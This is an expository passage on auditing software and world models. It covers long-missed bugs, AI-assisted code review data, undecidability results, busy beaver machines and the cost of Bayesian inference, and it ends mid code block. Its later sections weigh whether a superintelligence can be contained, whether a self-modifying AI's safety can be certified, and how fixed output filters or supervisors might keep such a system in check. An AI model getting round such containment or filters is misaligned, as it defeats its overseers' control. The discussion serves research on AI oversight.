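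Even a rule with one condition can be hard to understand. In *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"* (1993), Clancey looks back on a 1975 essay about why MYCIN's tetracycline rule was so puzzling. The rule excludes the antibiotic tetracycline for children under about seven. Anyone can predict what it does, but it omits the reason, which is that tetracycline permanently stains teeth that are still forming. A doctor who knows this can see that the rule should probably not apply when a child has a life-threatening infection and no other drug will work. Students and auditors who have only the rule can't tell whether it prevents deaths or stained teeth, or whether the age limit is right.

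MYCIN's rules were therefore readable, and in simple cases a reader could simulate them. But they lacked the information needed to judge whether their behavior was right in a case their authors had not considered. Comments beside each rule could supply some of that information if the authors wrote them and kept them up to date.

### Faults that survive for years in public code

Anyone can read the source code of open-source software, and many programmers hoped that with enough readers no serious fault would last long. Heartbleed, a fault in the OpenSSL library, was a prominent counterexample. OpenSSL encrypts much of the traffic on the web, and the fault became public in April 2014.

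OpenSSL had a feature that let one computer check that another was still connected. The first computer sent a short text and stated its length, and the second sent the text back. OpenSSL used the stated length without checking it. If an attacker sent one character and claimed to have sent 65,535, the server sent back that character and roughly 64 kilobytes of adjacent memory, which could include passwords and encryption keys.

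The faulty line behind OpenSSL's Heartbleed bug copied a given number of bytes from one place to another, and any C programmer could have explained it. It was dangerous because a check was missing a few lines earlier. One of OpenSSL's main developers reviewed the code before accepting it, and it then spent two years in released versions. The published standard for the feature requires programs to discard a message whose stated length is too large. A reviewer who compared the code with the standard point by point, as Basili and Selby's readers did with their specifications, would have had a good chance of noticing the missing check. Nobody knows how many people had read those lines, so Heartbleed is better evidence that public code often goes unread than that careful readers miss bugs.

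This explanation works less well for OpenBSD, an operating system whose developers are known for auditing their own code for security. In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic reported that its model Claude Mythos Preview had found a 27-year-old fault in OpenBSD that let an attacker crash a machine over the network. The fault was in code that tracks which parts of a transmission have arrived. When the other computer reports that it has received a range of data, OpenBSD checked the end of the range but not the start. The missing check was harmless by itself. Further on, the code could write to a list entry it had just deleted, but only if the start of the range was both below one number and above another, larger one. That condition looks impossible to meet, so a reader could reasonably have dismissed it.

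It was possible because of how OpenBSD compared positions in a transmission. Positions start again from zero after about 4.3 billion, so OpenBSD subtracted one from the other and used the sign of the result to decide which came first. This works only if the two are within about 2.1 billion of each other. The code didn't check the start of the range, so an attacker could choose a start far enough away that both comparisons came out true. As in the tank example, the failure needed several pieces of code that were each harmless or sensible on their own.

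Testing can miss such faults for just as long. Anthropic reported that the same model found a 16-year-old fault in FFmpeg, a widely used video library, in a line that automated tests had executed five million times. The line failed only for a very unusual video file. Basili and Selby likewise found that executing a statement gives little evidence of whether it is correct.

All of these were accidents. An author who wants a fault to survive review can choose its form with the reviewer in mind.

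### What AI reviewers add

In the OpenBSD case, an AI reviewer found a fault that people had overlooked for decades. According to Anthropic, the search took about a thousand runs and cost under $20,000 in total. A human team could hardly read the same system a thousand times, looking for something slightly different each time. Such repetition helps most when findings are easy to confirm. For example, a reviewer can confirm a suspected crash by sending the input and seeing whether the machine goes down, without having to trust the model's explanation.

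Many of the questions an auditor has to ask can't be tested this way. If a model flags the age limit in a medical system's rule as wrong, running the program won't show whether it is, and someone has to know why the limit is there. A list of confirmed faults also doesn't show how many are left. The search found dozens of other problems in OpenBSD, which suggests that the reviewer is good at finding faults but gives less assurance that few remain in the code.

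In everyday work, developers use AI reviewers for more modest purposes. Developers surveyed in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) reported that AI review improved quality and speed. They used it to generate comments on proposed changes, understand what a change does and decide which changes need a person's attention. Letting the AI choose saves time, but if it wrongly passes over a change, no person will look at it.

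### More code than people can review

AI systems also write code, and they have increased the amount of it faster than companies have found reviewers. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed a software company whose technical chief set a goal in June 2025 of using AI to double output within a year. The company measured output in pull requests, which are proposed changes to the shared code that colleagues can review before merging them. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. By the end of that period, about 90% of pull requests were labeled as written by AI.

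The number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its early 2025 level, while the number of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times its level then. The median pull request grew from 35 changed lines to 61. The table shows how review changed.

| Share of pull requests with | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| At least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | about 39% | about 21% |
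| An automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

Because the total number of pull requests grew so much, two opposing changes are hard to see in these percentages. People commented on about two-thirds more pull requests than before, so they were doing more substantive reviewing, but the number that no person reviewed rose roughly ninefold. Approvals without any comment stayed at about half of all pull requests, so each reviewer gave about twice as many of them. The reviewer may have read the change carefully or not at all before giving such an approval, and the records don't show which.

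People gave the AI's work no less attention than other work. When He and colleagues compared pull requests by the same author in the same month, those written by AI were just as likely to get a human review, and took about 20% longer to go from the first human review to acceptance. Human review became less common for all pull requests as volume rose.

This had no visible effect on quality. The share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise. In the one or two weeks after an AI-written change, developers were no more likely to follow it with a bug fix than with a new feature. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but point out that such measures miss defects, incidents and code that is hard to maintain. The measures also cover far too short a period to detect a fault like Heartbleed, which went undiscovered for two years. The company was unusually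 enthusiastic about AI and did not limit spending on it, so the shift may be smaller elsewhere.

Results from public projects are more mixed. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined open-source AI repositories from 224 organizations. Pull requests with no trace of AI received a formal human review about 80% of the time throughout the period, and the rate for those with traces of AI was a median of 8.1 percentage points lower. The gap disappears when the analysis is weighted by contributor, which suggests that a small number of prolific people account for it. Among contributors the paper calls "fleet operators", the review rate fell from about 50% in early 2024, before AI agents were in use, to below 30%. Since their rate was already low before agents, some of the difference comes from who these people are and not from the tools.

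Some companies have deliberately given up human review. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* quotes the instructions that the software company StrongDM gives its AI agents: "Code must not be reviewed by humans." Other developers object, or argue that people should still review code that raises particular concerns. An auditor therefore can't assume that anyone has read a program's source just because it is readable. He and colleagues recommend that companies decide in advance which changes may go through without human review, and keep track of the code that people no longer look at. An auditor could at least use that record to decide where to start reading.

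## What undecidability rules out and what it leaves open

Human reviewers miss faults and have less and less time to read, so an auditor might want a program that could read any other program and always correctly report whether it has some property. Mathematicians have known since the 1930s that such a program is impossible. The proof is short, and it rules out less than many people who cite it think.

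### The halting theorem

A program halts on an input if it eventually stops. With a volume of 10, `drain` halts at a rate of 4 and runs forever at a rate of 0. Suppose someone claims to have written a function `halts(program, data)` that takes the text of any program and an input for it, always finishes, and correctly returns `True` or `False`. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no such function can exist. A modern version of his argument uses the supposed function to write another one:

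```
def contrary(text):
    if halts(text, text):
        while True:
            pass
    return "stopped"
```

`contrary` takes the text of a program and calls `halts` to check whether that program would stop when given its own text as input. If so, `contrary` loops forever. Otherwise, it stops.

Suppose we run `contrary` on its own text. If `halts` returns `True`, meaning that `contrary` will stop, `contrary` enters the endless loop. If `halts` returns `False`, `contrary` stops at once. Either way, `halts` was wrong. Adding a special case for `contrary` would make `halts` a different function, and a new `contrary` built on that function would defeat it in the same way. Every proposed checker therefore fails on at least one program, which is what it means for the halting problem to be undecidable.

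### From halting to an auditor's question

An auditor is more likely to want to know whether a world model ever predicts some outcome X, such as an overflowing tank. This question is undecidable too. The proof is a reduction: it shows that anyone who could always answer the auditor's question could also solve the halting problem. Take any program and any input for it, and write this model around them:

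```
def model(state, action):
    run(program, data)
    return X
```

Here `run` executes the program on the data and discards the result. If the program halts, the model predicts X for every state and action. If it doesn't, the model never reaches its last line and predicts nothing. A checker that could correctly determine whether any world model ever predicts X could therefore determine whether any given program halts, which no procedure can do.

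The model above has an obvious flaw, since it may never give an answer. But the question stays undecidable even for models that always answer. Let `state` be a whole number, such as the minutes since the simulation began:

```
def clocked(state, action):
    if stops_within(program, data, state):
        return X
    return "normal"
```

`stops_within` runs the program for at most `state` steps and returns `True` if the program finishes within them. Every call to `clocked` finishes, but `clocked` predicts X for some state only if the program halts.

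Henry Gordon Rice published the general result in 1953. Rice's theorem states that every non-trivial property of the function a program computes is undecidable. The function here means the program's outputs for all possible inputs, and a property of it is non-trivial if some programs have it and others lack it.

The proof follows the same pattern. Some programs never return anything, whatever their input. Suppose that they lack the property in question. (If they have it, the argument works for the opposite property, and a checker for one is a checker for the other.) Choose any program `good` that has the property, and build this one:

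```
def mixed(x):
    run(program, data)
    return good(x)
```

If `program` halts, `mixed` computes the same function as `good` and has the property. Otherwise `mixed` never returns anything and lacks it. A checker for the property would again solve the halting problem.

### The exact limits of the theorem

Rice's theorem rules out a single procedure that always finishes and correctly decides, for every program, whether its behavior has a given nontrivial property. An auditor can often do without one of these conditions, either because only one program matters or because the checker may decline to answer. A sound analysis never approves a program that lacks the property. A checker that rejects everything is sound but useless, so a good analysis also approves enough of the programs that have the property to be worth running.

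The theorem doesn't apply to properties of the text, such as having fewer than 100 lines or using a variable named `pump`. It also doesn't rule out checking whether a program stops within 1,000 steps on a given input, because anyone can run it for that many steps.

Even when a property is undecidable, it may be possible to confirm one of the two answers. To look for a prediction of X, an auditor can run the model on one input for one step, then on two inputs for two steps each, then on three for three, and so on, so that an endless run never holds up the others. If the model predicts X for any input, this search will eventually find it. If the model never does, the search continues forever, and the auditor can never conclude from it that X won't turn up, which is the assurance needed when X is dangerous.

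### Very short programs that nobody can predict

The programs in these proofs contain other programs, which may be long, so it would be natural to expect short programs to be safe from such trouble. The following function is barely longer than `drain`:

```
def steps(n):
    count = 0
    while n != 1:
        if n % 2 == 0:
            n = n // 2
        else:
            n = 3 * n + 1
        count = count + 1
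    return count
```

One program repeatedly halves a number if it is even, or triples it and adds 1 if it is odd, and counts the steps until it reaches 1. Starting from 26, it passes through 13, 40, 20, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1, which is 10 steps. Starting from 27, it takes 111 steps. The number rises and falls many times, peaks at 9,232 on step 77, and reaches 40 only on step 103, then follows the same last eight steps as the run from 26. A reader who understood every line and had traced the run from 26 would have had no reason to expect the run from 27 to be so much longer.

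The Collatz conjecture, that every positive whole number eventually reaches 1, has gone unproven for decades. Running `steps` on more numbers can't prove it, and if some number climbs forever, running `steps` on that number won't show that it does.

The Collatz conjecture is unsolved but not undecidable, because undecidability concerns infinite families of questions and the conjecture is a single yes-or-no question. Either a procedure that always prints "yes" or one that always prints "no" answers it correctly, and the difficulty is knowing which. An auditor with a single hard program faces the same kind of difficulty, and a new idea may overcome it.

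Mathematicians have used Turing machines, the simple imaginary computers that Turing defined for his proof, to explore how small a hard program can be. A Turing machine moves along an endless tape of cells, each holding a 0 or a 1, and is always in one of a fixed number of states. The current state and the symbol in the current cell determine what it writes, which way it moves and which state it enters next. The busy beaver number BB(n) is the largest number of steps taken by any n-state machine that halts when started on a tape of zeros.

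No procedure can compute BB(n) for every n, because such a procedure would solve the halting problem for these machines, which is also undecidable. An n-state machine still running after BB(n) steps will never stop, so running it that long would show whether it halts. Each BB(n) is still a definite number that people may be able to find.

In 2024 an online collaboration called bbchallenge proved that BB(5) is 47,176,870. It was the first new busy beaver value in over 40 years. *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues, 2025) reports that the proof determines whether each of 181,385,789 five-state machines halts. The collaboration used the proof assistant Coq, a program that checks each step of a mathematical proof.

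The next value is out of reach for now. Brubaker, in *why busy beaver hunters fear the antihydra*, describes finding BB(6) as straightforward in principle, since one can begin by listing every machine. But a six-state machine called Antihydra stands in the way. bbchallenge records that a contributor named mxdys first reported its erratic behavior in June 2024. This is the whole machine:

| State | If the cell holds 0 | If the cell holds 1 |
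|---|---|---|
| A | write 1, go right, enter B | write 1, go right, stay in A |
| B | write 0, go left, enter C | write 1, go left, enter E |
| C | write 1, go left, enter D | write 1, go left, stay in C |
| D | write 1, go left, enter A | write 0, go left, enter B |
| E | write 1, go left, enter F | write 1, go right, stay in E |
| F | halt | write 0, go right, enter A |

Another contributor, Racheline, soon worked out the arithmetic that the machine carries out. With a small change of variables, Antihydra halts if and only if this program does:

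```
h = 8
counter = 0
while counter >= 0:
    if h % 2 == 0:
        counter = counter + 2
    else:
        counter = counter - 1
    h = h + h // 2
```

Each round, `h` grows by half, rounded down, so it runs through 8, 12, 18, 27, 40, 60, 90, 135 and so on. Even values add 2 to the counter and odd values subtract 1. The program stops only if odd values outnumber even ones by more than two to one. After fifteen rounds the counter is at 12.

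Nobody has proved whether the counter ever falls below zero, but it seems very unlikely. If even and odd values of `h` came up like fair coin flips, the counter would rise by half a unit per round on average, and its chance of ever falling below zero from a value m would be about 0.618 to the power m + 1. That is roughly 1 in 500 from 12, and 1 in 10²⁰⁹ from 1,000. But `h` isn't random, so this argument is only heuristic. In 2026, bbchallenge's *BB(6)* listed several six-state machines with similar open problems, and noted that such arguments suggest an answer for all but one of them. bbchallenge still treats BB(6) as unsolved, and says that finding it will require solving Antihydra's problem, which resembles the Collatz conjecture. The longest-running six-state machine known to halt, which mxdys found in June 2025, involves numbers too large to write out in standard notation, according to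 Quanta Magazine's *Busy Beaver Hunters Reach Numbers That Overwhelm Ordinary Math* (2025).

In October 2026 the Russian news report *ИИ Google DeepMind самостоятельно вывел и доказал математические закономерности* (2026) described a system from Google DeepMind and the University of Cambridge that helps analyze these machines. Algorithms look for recurring structures in a machine's runs, the language model Gemini proposes compact rules that would explain them, and the proof assistant Lean 4 checks the resulting proofs. The system proved new rules for 11 six-state machines that had no documented analysis. Each rule describes exactly what its machine does, many steps at a time, but nobody knows whether any of the 11 halts. An auditor could likewise have an exact, verified account of how a world model works without knowing whether it ever predicts X.

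ZFC, the list of axioms from which mathematicians derive nearly all their theorems, can't settle whether some machines halt. One such Turing machine works through the consequences of the axioms one by one and halts if it finds a contradiction. If ZFC is consistent, the machine runs forever, but a theorem of Kurt Gödel implies that ZFC can't prove this. The smallest known machine whose halting ZFC can't settle seems to have 549 states, according to a social media post by theHigherGeometer (2026), and an auditor is unlikely to find anything like it in a model of a water tank.

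### Whether the theorems make AI impossible to contain

Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues applied the halting theorem to superintelligence, a hypothetical AI far more intelligent than any person, in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (2021). They imagine a function `Harm(R, D)` that decides whether program R will harm humans in world state D. A second function, `Control(R, D)`, lets R run if and only if it will do no harm. To show that `Harm` can't exist, they define a program that runs an arbitrary Turing machine T on an input I and then runs a procedure that harms humans. T is isolated from the world and can't hurt anyone, so the program does harm exactly when T halts. This is the reduction used above for world models, with harm in place of X, and it is correct.

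The implications for a real AI are less clear. Alfonseca and colleagues assume that a superintelligence must be able to simulate any Turing machine on any input, and conclude that containing it is impossible in principle. But their `Control` must allow every harmless program as well as block every harmful one. The theorem leaves open a more cautious check that never approves a harmful program because it refuses to run anything it can't classify as harmless. They write that in the best case an arbitrarily small but positive error rate will remain, which is true only if needless refusals count as errors. Such a check may still refuse so much that the AI is of little use, a conflict between security and usefulness that they discuss elsewhere in the paper.

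They also claim that `Harm` would have to simulate R to predict what it does. But a proof can cover infinitely many runs at once, and the theorem doesn't rule out proofs about particular programs. For example, the `while` line of `drain` is enough to show that `drain` never returns a positive volume.

The following month, researchers at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) made this point their main objection in *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021). Their example is a program that prints "I am not dangerous" and stops, which is entirely predictable. No procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement, but people still proved Pythagoras' theorem. Similarly, an auditor needs to know about only one program, and engineers regularly reason successfully about the programs they write. CSER adds that designers could build an AI that doesn't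 run arbitrary programs as part of its own operation. A person with pencil and paper could also carry out any program, but people have reasons for what they choose to work out.

The forum post *Rice's Theorem says that AIs can't determine much* argues from the theorem that one AI can't reliably learn how another makes decisions by studying its source code. Commenters point out that people can still prove things about a specific program, and that in some programming languages every program that compiles will halt.

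CSER's distinction between a particular program and an arbitrary one is sound, but it helps less when the particular program is an interpreter, which runs other programs. A Python interpreter is a single program, and no procedure can correctly predict for every input whether it will stop. The same would be true of a world model that could simulate any software running on a computer network, with no limit on time or memory. An auditor could prove many things about such a model but couldn't have a general method for working out in advance what it would predict for every piece of software. CSER's proposal to avoid running arbitrary programs would remove this problem, but it would be a considerable restriction, because much of what AI coding agents do is write and run new programs.

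CSER also writes that it takes deliberate effort to write a program whose outcome is unpredictable in principle. Antihydra makes this less reassuring, because it came out of a search through small machines and nobody designed it to be difficult. People usually write loops intending them to end, but when a system generates and tests huge numbers of candidate rules, there may be no such intention behind each one.

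Alfonseca and colleagues used busy beavers to illustrate how hard containment would be. When they wrote, BB(5) was unknown and about 40 five-state machines were unresolved. They reasoned that a superintelligence would be even harder to analyze because it would have far more states. bbchallenge has since resolved every five-state machine, so a proof can eventually settle even very stubborn cases. The number of states is also a poor guide to difficulty. A million-line program that only prints fixed sentences is easier to predict than Antihydra, which has six states.

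They are more cautious in their discussion than in their title. They note that people run billions of programs without any proof of safety, and are confident for practical purposes that these programs are not among the troublesome cases. They say computability theory can't be used to determine whether the same confidence would be justified for a superintelligence. CSER accepts that complex AI systems may be hard to predict in practice and calls their unintended consequences a great potential source of risk.

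### Properties of how a program runs

Fox (2024), in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, makes a more technical objection. Rice's theorem covers what a program computes, not how it does so. Two programs can give the same output for every input even if one of them briefly writes a secret into its memory and erases it before answering. Anyone watching the memory could read the secret. If a contained machine is one that doesn't leak secrets, only the other program is contained, even though both compute the same function. Fox concludes that Rice's theorem doesn't show that containment is undecidable, and that the question remains open.

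Fox is right about what Rice's theorem covers, but a direct reduction from the halting problem can still show that some questions about how programs run are undecidable. One such question is whether a program ever writes the secret into its memory. For any program T, we can build a program that runs T and then writes the secret. As long as it stores T's data in symbols that don't occur in the secret, it writes the secret exactly when T halts. A checker that answered this question for every program would again solve the halting problem. Containment can therefore be undecidable even where Rice's theorem doesn't apply.

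Time limits make a bigger difference. Fox suggests that intelligence and morality depend partly on speed. If ChatGPT took a year to answer each question, people would hardly call it intelligent, and a self-driving bus that is still deliberating as it heads for a cliff can't be making a moral decision. A program that must answer within a fixed number of steps can read only a limited amount of input, so there are finitely many cases to check, and an auditor can in principle run them all.

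### Finite memory and programs that always halt

Every real computer has a fixed amount of memory, which appears to remove the problem. A memory of M bits can be in at most 2ᴹ states. If a program runs for more steps than that without new input or randomness, it must have returned to an earlier state and will repeat forever. Halting is then decidable by running the program for 2ᴹ steps and checking whether it has stopped.

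Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024), in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, accept this but consider it of little practical value. One megabit of memory already allows 2¹'⁰⁰⁰'⁰⁰⁰ states, and they would prefer a limit of around 2⁸⁰ steps. They also argue that checking a computer takes a much bigger one, which needs a bigger one still to check it, and so on. This is overstated, because the checker needs only about twice the memory, half for the simulated program and half for a counter, and the obstacle is the time the check would take.

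A memory limit can also change the question. Antihydra's `h` grows by half each round, so a computer with 8 gigabytes of memory would run out and crash the program within about 120 billion rounds. An auditor could then truthfully report that the program stops, but still wouldn't know whether the counter ever falls below zero.

Melo and colleagues call an AI aligned if a judge function approves its output for every input. Since no procedure can check an arbitrary AI for this property, they conclude that developers should build AI from parts already proved to be aligned and combine them in ways that preserve alignment. They also want every system to halt after a limited number of steps. A neural network without loops already does this, because it performs a fixed number of calculations. An agent that runs the network in a loop can lose this guarantee, so they would add a counter or some other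 mechanism that forces the agent into a final state.

If a system always halts, developers can attach a filter that checks each output and replaces any it rejects with a harmless substitute. For `drain`, the filter could replace negative volumes with 0. At a rate of 9, a planner would then count 10 units of water leaving the tank instead of 18, so it would gain nothing by overshooting. At a rate of 0, the filter would not help, because the loop would still run forever and never produce an output to check.

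However, a program can halt, pass its judge and still be wrong. Suppose `drain` stops after 1,000 passes through its loop. With a volume of 10,000 and a rate of 1, it returns 9,000. The judge approves this result because it is not negative, but the specification requires 0. Melo and colleagues state that halting makes alignment decidable but does not ensure it, and that the same method could produce a provably misaligned system.

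Their claim that halting makes other properties decidable also depends on a limit on input length. In their main example, every input is L bits long, so there are 2ᴸ inputs to check. The claim fails if inputs can be any length. Every call to `clocked` still halts, but no procedure can determine for every such model whether it ever predicts X. An auditor who wants a decidable question therefore needs a limit on input length as well as running time, and even then the answer may take too much computation to find.

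### Impossibility claims from 2026

Agarwal (2026), in *No Certificate for Alignment*, argues that no procedure can certify alignment over unlimited inputs while being sound (it never approves a misaligned system), complete (it never rejects an aligned one) and tractable (it finishes in reasonable time). Any two of these properties are possible together.

Part of the argument uses Rice's theorem, but only for AI systems that can carry out any computation. Agarwal notes that deployed language models cannot, because their input length and numerical precision are limited. For these models, the argument relies instead on the result that verifying neural networks is NP-hard, which means that every known method can take exponentially long in the worst case.

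The other part concerns evidence from tests. Agarwal's example is a classifier that takes a number between 0 and 1 and outputs 1 if it is above a threshold. The classifier counts as aligned if the threshold is at most 0.05. Classifiers with thresholds of 0.04 and 0.06 give different outputs only for inputs between those two values, so an auditor who tests them on 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 0.9 will see identical results. However many inputs the auditor tests, some thresholds will always be too close together for the tests to distinguish.

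This is a good argument against relying on tests alone. But it assumes that the auditor learns about the system only by trying inputs, although Agarwal's definition gives the verifier the system itself. Anyone who can read the classifier can see whether its threshold is 0.04 or 0.06, while no finite number of tests can settle that question for every threshold. The theorem therefore doesn't limit auditors who have the text and can reason about it, though they may run into the difficulties described in the first part of the argument.

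*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) responds to the proposal by Melo and colleagues. The paper accepts that an auditor can in principle verify one fixed, finite system. But an AI that rewrites itself may become a different system, and a certificate would have to cover everything it might become. Boris Trakhtenbrot's 1950 theorem implies that no procedure can decide, for every statement in a standard logical language, whether it holds in all finite structures. The paper applies this result to safety across all finite hardware configurations. It also applies Rice's theorem to the property "its successor is safe", arguing that no algorithm can determine in general whether a safety property will survive a system's next modification. It therefore concludes that automatic certification can last only for systems whose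 behavior has stopped changing.

The general result is correct, but it doesn't rule out verifying some safety properties in some systems. Suppose an AI can rewrite its tank model in any way but can't change a fixed outer program that stops each run after 1,000 steps and replaces any negative or missing result with 0. The model's predictions can keep changing indefinitely, but the system will never predict a negative volume. An auditor has to verify the outer program, and whatever prevents the AI from altering it, only once.

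Gumbau Mezquita counts such shields as a sacrifice of generality, so the disagreement is partly over whether an AI that can't edit its own filter is still fully general. Gumbau Mezquita also argues that supervision leads to an endless regress, because any supervisor able to audit a general AI must be a general AI too. That may be true of a supervisor that has to judge everything the AI does. A filter that compares a number with zero needs no intelligence, but it protects against only one narrow kind of failure. Nobody has a comparably simple test for harm to people, and Melo and colleagues consider defining the judge the main practical difficulty in their proposal.

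## Models that are easy to read and costly to run

Even when a question is decidable, answering it may take more computation than anyone has available. This often happens with symbolic world models because their notation is compact. A few pages of rules or probabilities can determine the answers to a vast number of questions, but someone still has to compute each answer.

### A probability that no table contains

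*Aspects of Bayesian Networks* (Højsgaard, 2021) works through a small network about a wet lawn, and its numbers can also be used for the pavement in Pearl's example. In this version, rain affects the sprinkler directly, because people rarely water in the rain. The probability of rain is 0.2. The sprinkler is on with probability 0.01 if it rains and 0.4 if it doesn't. The pavement is wet with probability 0.99 if it rains and the sprinkler is on, 0.9 with the sprinkler alone, 0.8 with rain alone and 0 with neither.

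Those seven numbers are the whole model. Suppose someone sees that the pavement is wet and asks how likely it is to have rained. There are four combinations of rain and sprinkler, and multiplying the relevant table entries gives the probability of each combination occurring with a wet pavement.

| Rain | Sprinkler | Probability, with wet pavement |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | On | 0.2 × 0.01 × 0.99 = 0.00198 |
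| Yes | Off | 0.2 × 0.99 × 0.8 = 0.15840 |
| No | On | 0.8 × 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.28800 |
| No | Off | 0.8 × 0.6 × 0 = 0 |

The pavement is therefore wet with probability 0.44838, and the two rows with rain contribute 0.16038 of that:

P(rain | wet) = 0.16038 / 0.44838 ≈ 0.36

The probability of rain given a wet pavement, 0.36, appears in none of the tables and is hard to guess from them. The sprinkler is the likelier cause, because dry weather is four times as common as rain and the sprinkler is on for 40% of it. A reader who sees that rain wets the pavement at least 80% of the time may well conclude instead that a wet pavement means rain. If the owner used the sprinkler less, so that the 0.4 became 0.1, the probability of rain would nearly double to 0.69, and an auditor who checked only the tables for rain and wetness would miss the change.

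### Why inference becomes expensive

With n yes-or-no variables there are 2ⁿ combinations of values, so 30 variables have 1,073,741,824. In *Lecture on Uncertainty (Belief Networks)*, Fisher (2019) calculates that if each of the 30 variables has at most five parents (variables with arrows pointing to it), the network takes no more than 960 numbers to write down. A computer can add up a billion products in seconds, so 30 variables are still manageable. With the same limit on parents, a network of 100 variables needs at most 3,200 numbers but has about 1.3 × 10³⁰ combinations, which would take about 40 trillion years to go through at a billion per second.

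There are much better methods than listing every combination. But Gregory Cooper proved in 1990 that exact inference, which means calculating the exact probability of a variable given the observed values of others, is NP-hard. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which a proposed solution can be checked quickly. A problem is NP-hard if a fast method for it would give a fast method for every problem in NP. A method is "fast" if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. Most computer scientists believe that no fast method exists for NP-hard problems, though nobody has proved it.

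*Complexity of Inference in Bayesian Networks* (Huggins, 2013) explains that the result holds because a network can encode a logic puzzle. One such puzzle has 100 switches and 400 conditions, such as "switch 3 is on, or switch 8 is off, or switch 41 is on", and the task is to determine whether any setting of the switches meets every condition. In the corresponding network, each switch has a probability of 0.5 of being on. Each condition has a node with a table of zeros and ones, and a chain of further nodes combines the conditions one after another, so that the last node is "yes" only if they all hold. This network needs fewer than 5,000 numbers, and a reader can check any one of its tables at a glance. The probability that the last node is "yes" equals the number of settings that solve the puzzle, divided by 2¹⁰⁰. Anyone who could quickly calculate such probabilities in every network could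 therefore quickly solve every puzzle of this kind.

Explaining an observation can be just as hard. An auditor might want to know the most probable set of values for all the variables, given that a tank overflowed. *Finding MAPs for belief networks is NP-hard* proves that finding this set is NP-hard, even when the size of the written network grows only in proportion to the number of variables.

Paul Dagum and Michael Luby showed in 1993 that guaranteeing even a rough answer, which would often be enough, is also NP-hard. Their result covers absolute approximation, where the answer must be within a fixed distance of the true probability, and relative approximation, where it must be within a fixed factor. The textbook chapter *Reasoning with Uncertainty* adds that the absolute version is NP-hard for any permitted error below 0.5. Even a limit just below 0.5 is a very weak requirement, since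 always answering 0.5 is never off by more than 0.5. According to Huggins, methods that use random numbers very probably can't avoid this difficulty either.

Simulation still works well for many questions. A program can draw a value for rain, then for the sprinkler, then for the pavement, and count how often the pavement ends up wet. Ten thousand such runs will usually give the frequency to within a percentage point, even for one variable in a network of thousands. Simulation is harder when the question depends on an observation. To estimate the probability of rain given a wet pavement, the program has to discard every run in which the pavement stays dry, which leaves about 4,480 of the 10,000. If the observation is a one-in-a-billion event, the program will discard practically all of them. Dagum and Chavez (1993), in *Approximating Probabilistic Inference in Bayesian Belief Networks*, note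 that probabilities near zero cause trouble for simulation, and that it is NP-hard even to tell whether a probability is above zero. So an auditor can estimate with little computation how often a modeled tank overflows if it overflows fairly often, but a rare disaster, which probably matters more, may never occur in the runs.

### Networks that stay cheap

These results concern the worst case. *A combination of exact algorithms for inference on Bayesian belief networks* (2022) points out that Cooper's result covers networks of every type with any of the variables observed, and that some algorithms do much better on certain classes of network. Højsgaard notes that 80 variables with ten values each have 10⁸⁰ combinations, roughly the number of atoms in the universe, yet the software package gRain has handled a genetics network with 80,000 nodes. gRain does many small calculations on groups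 of related variables and passes the results from one group to the next, so it never builds the full table of combinations.

The saving is easiest to see in a chain of 30 variables, where each depends only on the one before it:

P(next is yes) = P(yes | previous yes) · P(previous yes) + P(yes | previous no) · P(previous no)

Applying this formula 29 times takes 58 multiplications and gives the probability for the last variable without going through a billion combinations.

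Treewidth measures how far a network is from being a tree. It is roughly one less than the largest number of variables that an efficient algorithm must process together. In a tree, where each variable has at most one parent, the treewidth is 1 and inference time grows in proportion to the number of variables. With yes-or-no variables, each additional unit of treewidth doubles the largest table that the standard exact method needs.

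Inference can be hard even in a sparse network, where each variable has few parents, although people often argue that inference in real networks is easy because they are sparse. Suppose a model of a forest fire divides a map into 100 by 100 squares, and whether a square burns depends only on the square to its left and the square above it. No table needs more than four numbers, but the treewidth is at least 100, so the standard method would need a table with more than 10³⁰ entries. A reader who inspects the squares one at a time won't see the problem, because treewidth is a property of the whole network.

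Chandrasekaran, Srebro and Harsha proved in *Complexity of Inference in Graphical Models* (2012) that low treewidth is the only restriction on a network's structure that can guarantee fast inference. Their proof relied on a widely believed assumption about computation and on a hypothesis about graphs that mathematicians have since proved. The theorem covers only guarantees that hold for any numbers in the network's tables, so inference in a network with high treewidth may still be fast for some numbers.

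In 1997 Dagum and Luby gave a fast randomized method for relative approximation in networks without extreme probabilities. As Huggins explains the condition, the ratio between the largest and smallest probabilities that a variable's table gives for the same value must not be too large. The ratio is 40 for the sprinkler being on (0.4 to 0.01), but infinite for the pavement being wet, because that table contains a 0. Huggins concludes that determinism is the obstacle. This is a problem for symbolic world models, because the method's guarantee doesn't cover a rule such as "if the valve is shut, no water flows", which is about as readable as a rule can be.

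Designers can also build a network with low treewidth from the start. *Advances in Learning Bayesian Networks of Bounded Treewidth* (2014) cites evidence that limiting treewidth reduces expressiveness only slightly on real data and may even improve predictions on new data. Finding the best network within the limit is NP-hard when the limit is above one, but designers do that work once, while users may query the finished model many times. An auditor with a say in the design could reasonably ask for such a limit.

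### Programs without a shortcut

When the model is a program that always stops, running it will eventually give the answer, but a reader may be able to find it sooner. With a volume of one billion and a rate of 7, `drain` goes through its loop about 143 million times. The number of passes is the volume divided by the rate, rounded up, so a reader can work out with one division that the function returns −1.

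Some programs have no such shortcut. In 1965 Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns proved the time hierarchy theorem, which states that computers can solve more problems if they have substantially more time. The proof adds a clock to the argument behind the halting theorem:

```
def contrary_clock(text):
    finished, answer = run_for(text, text, len(text) ** 3)
    if finished:
        return not answer
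    return True
```

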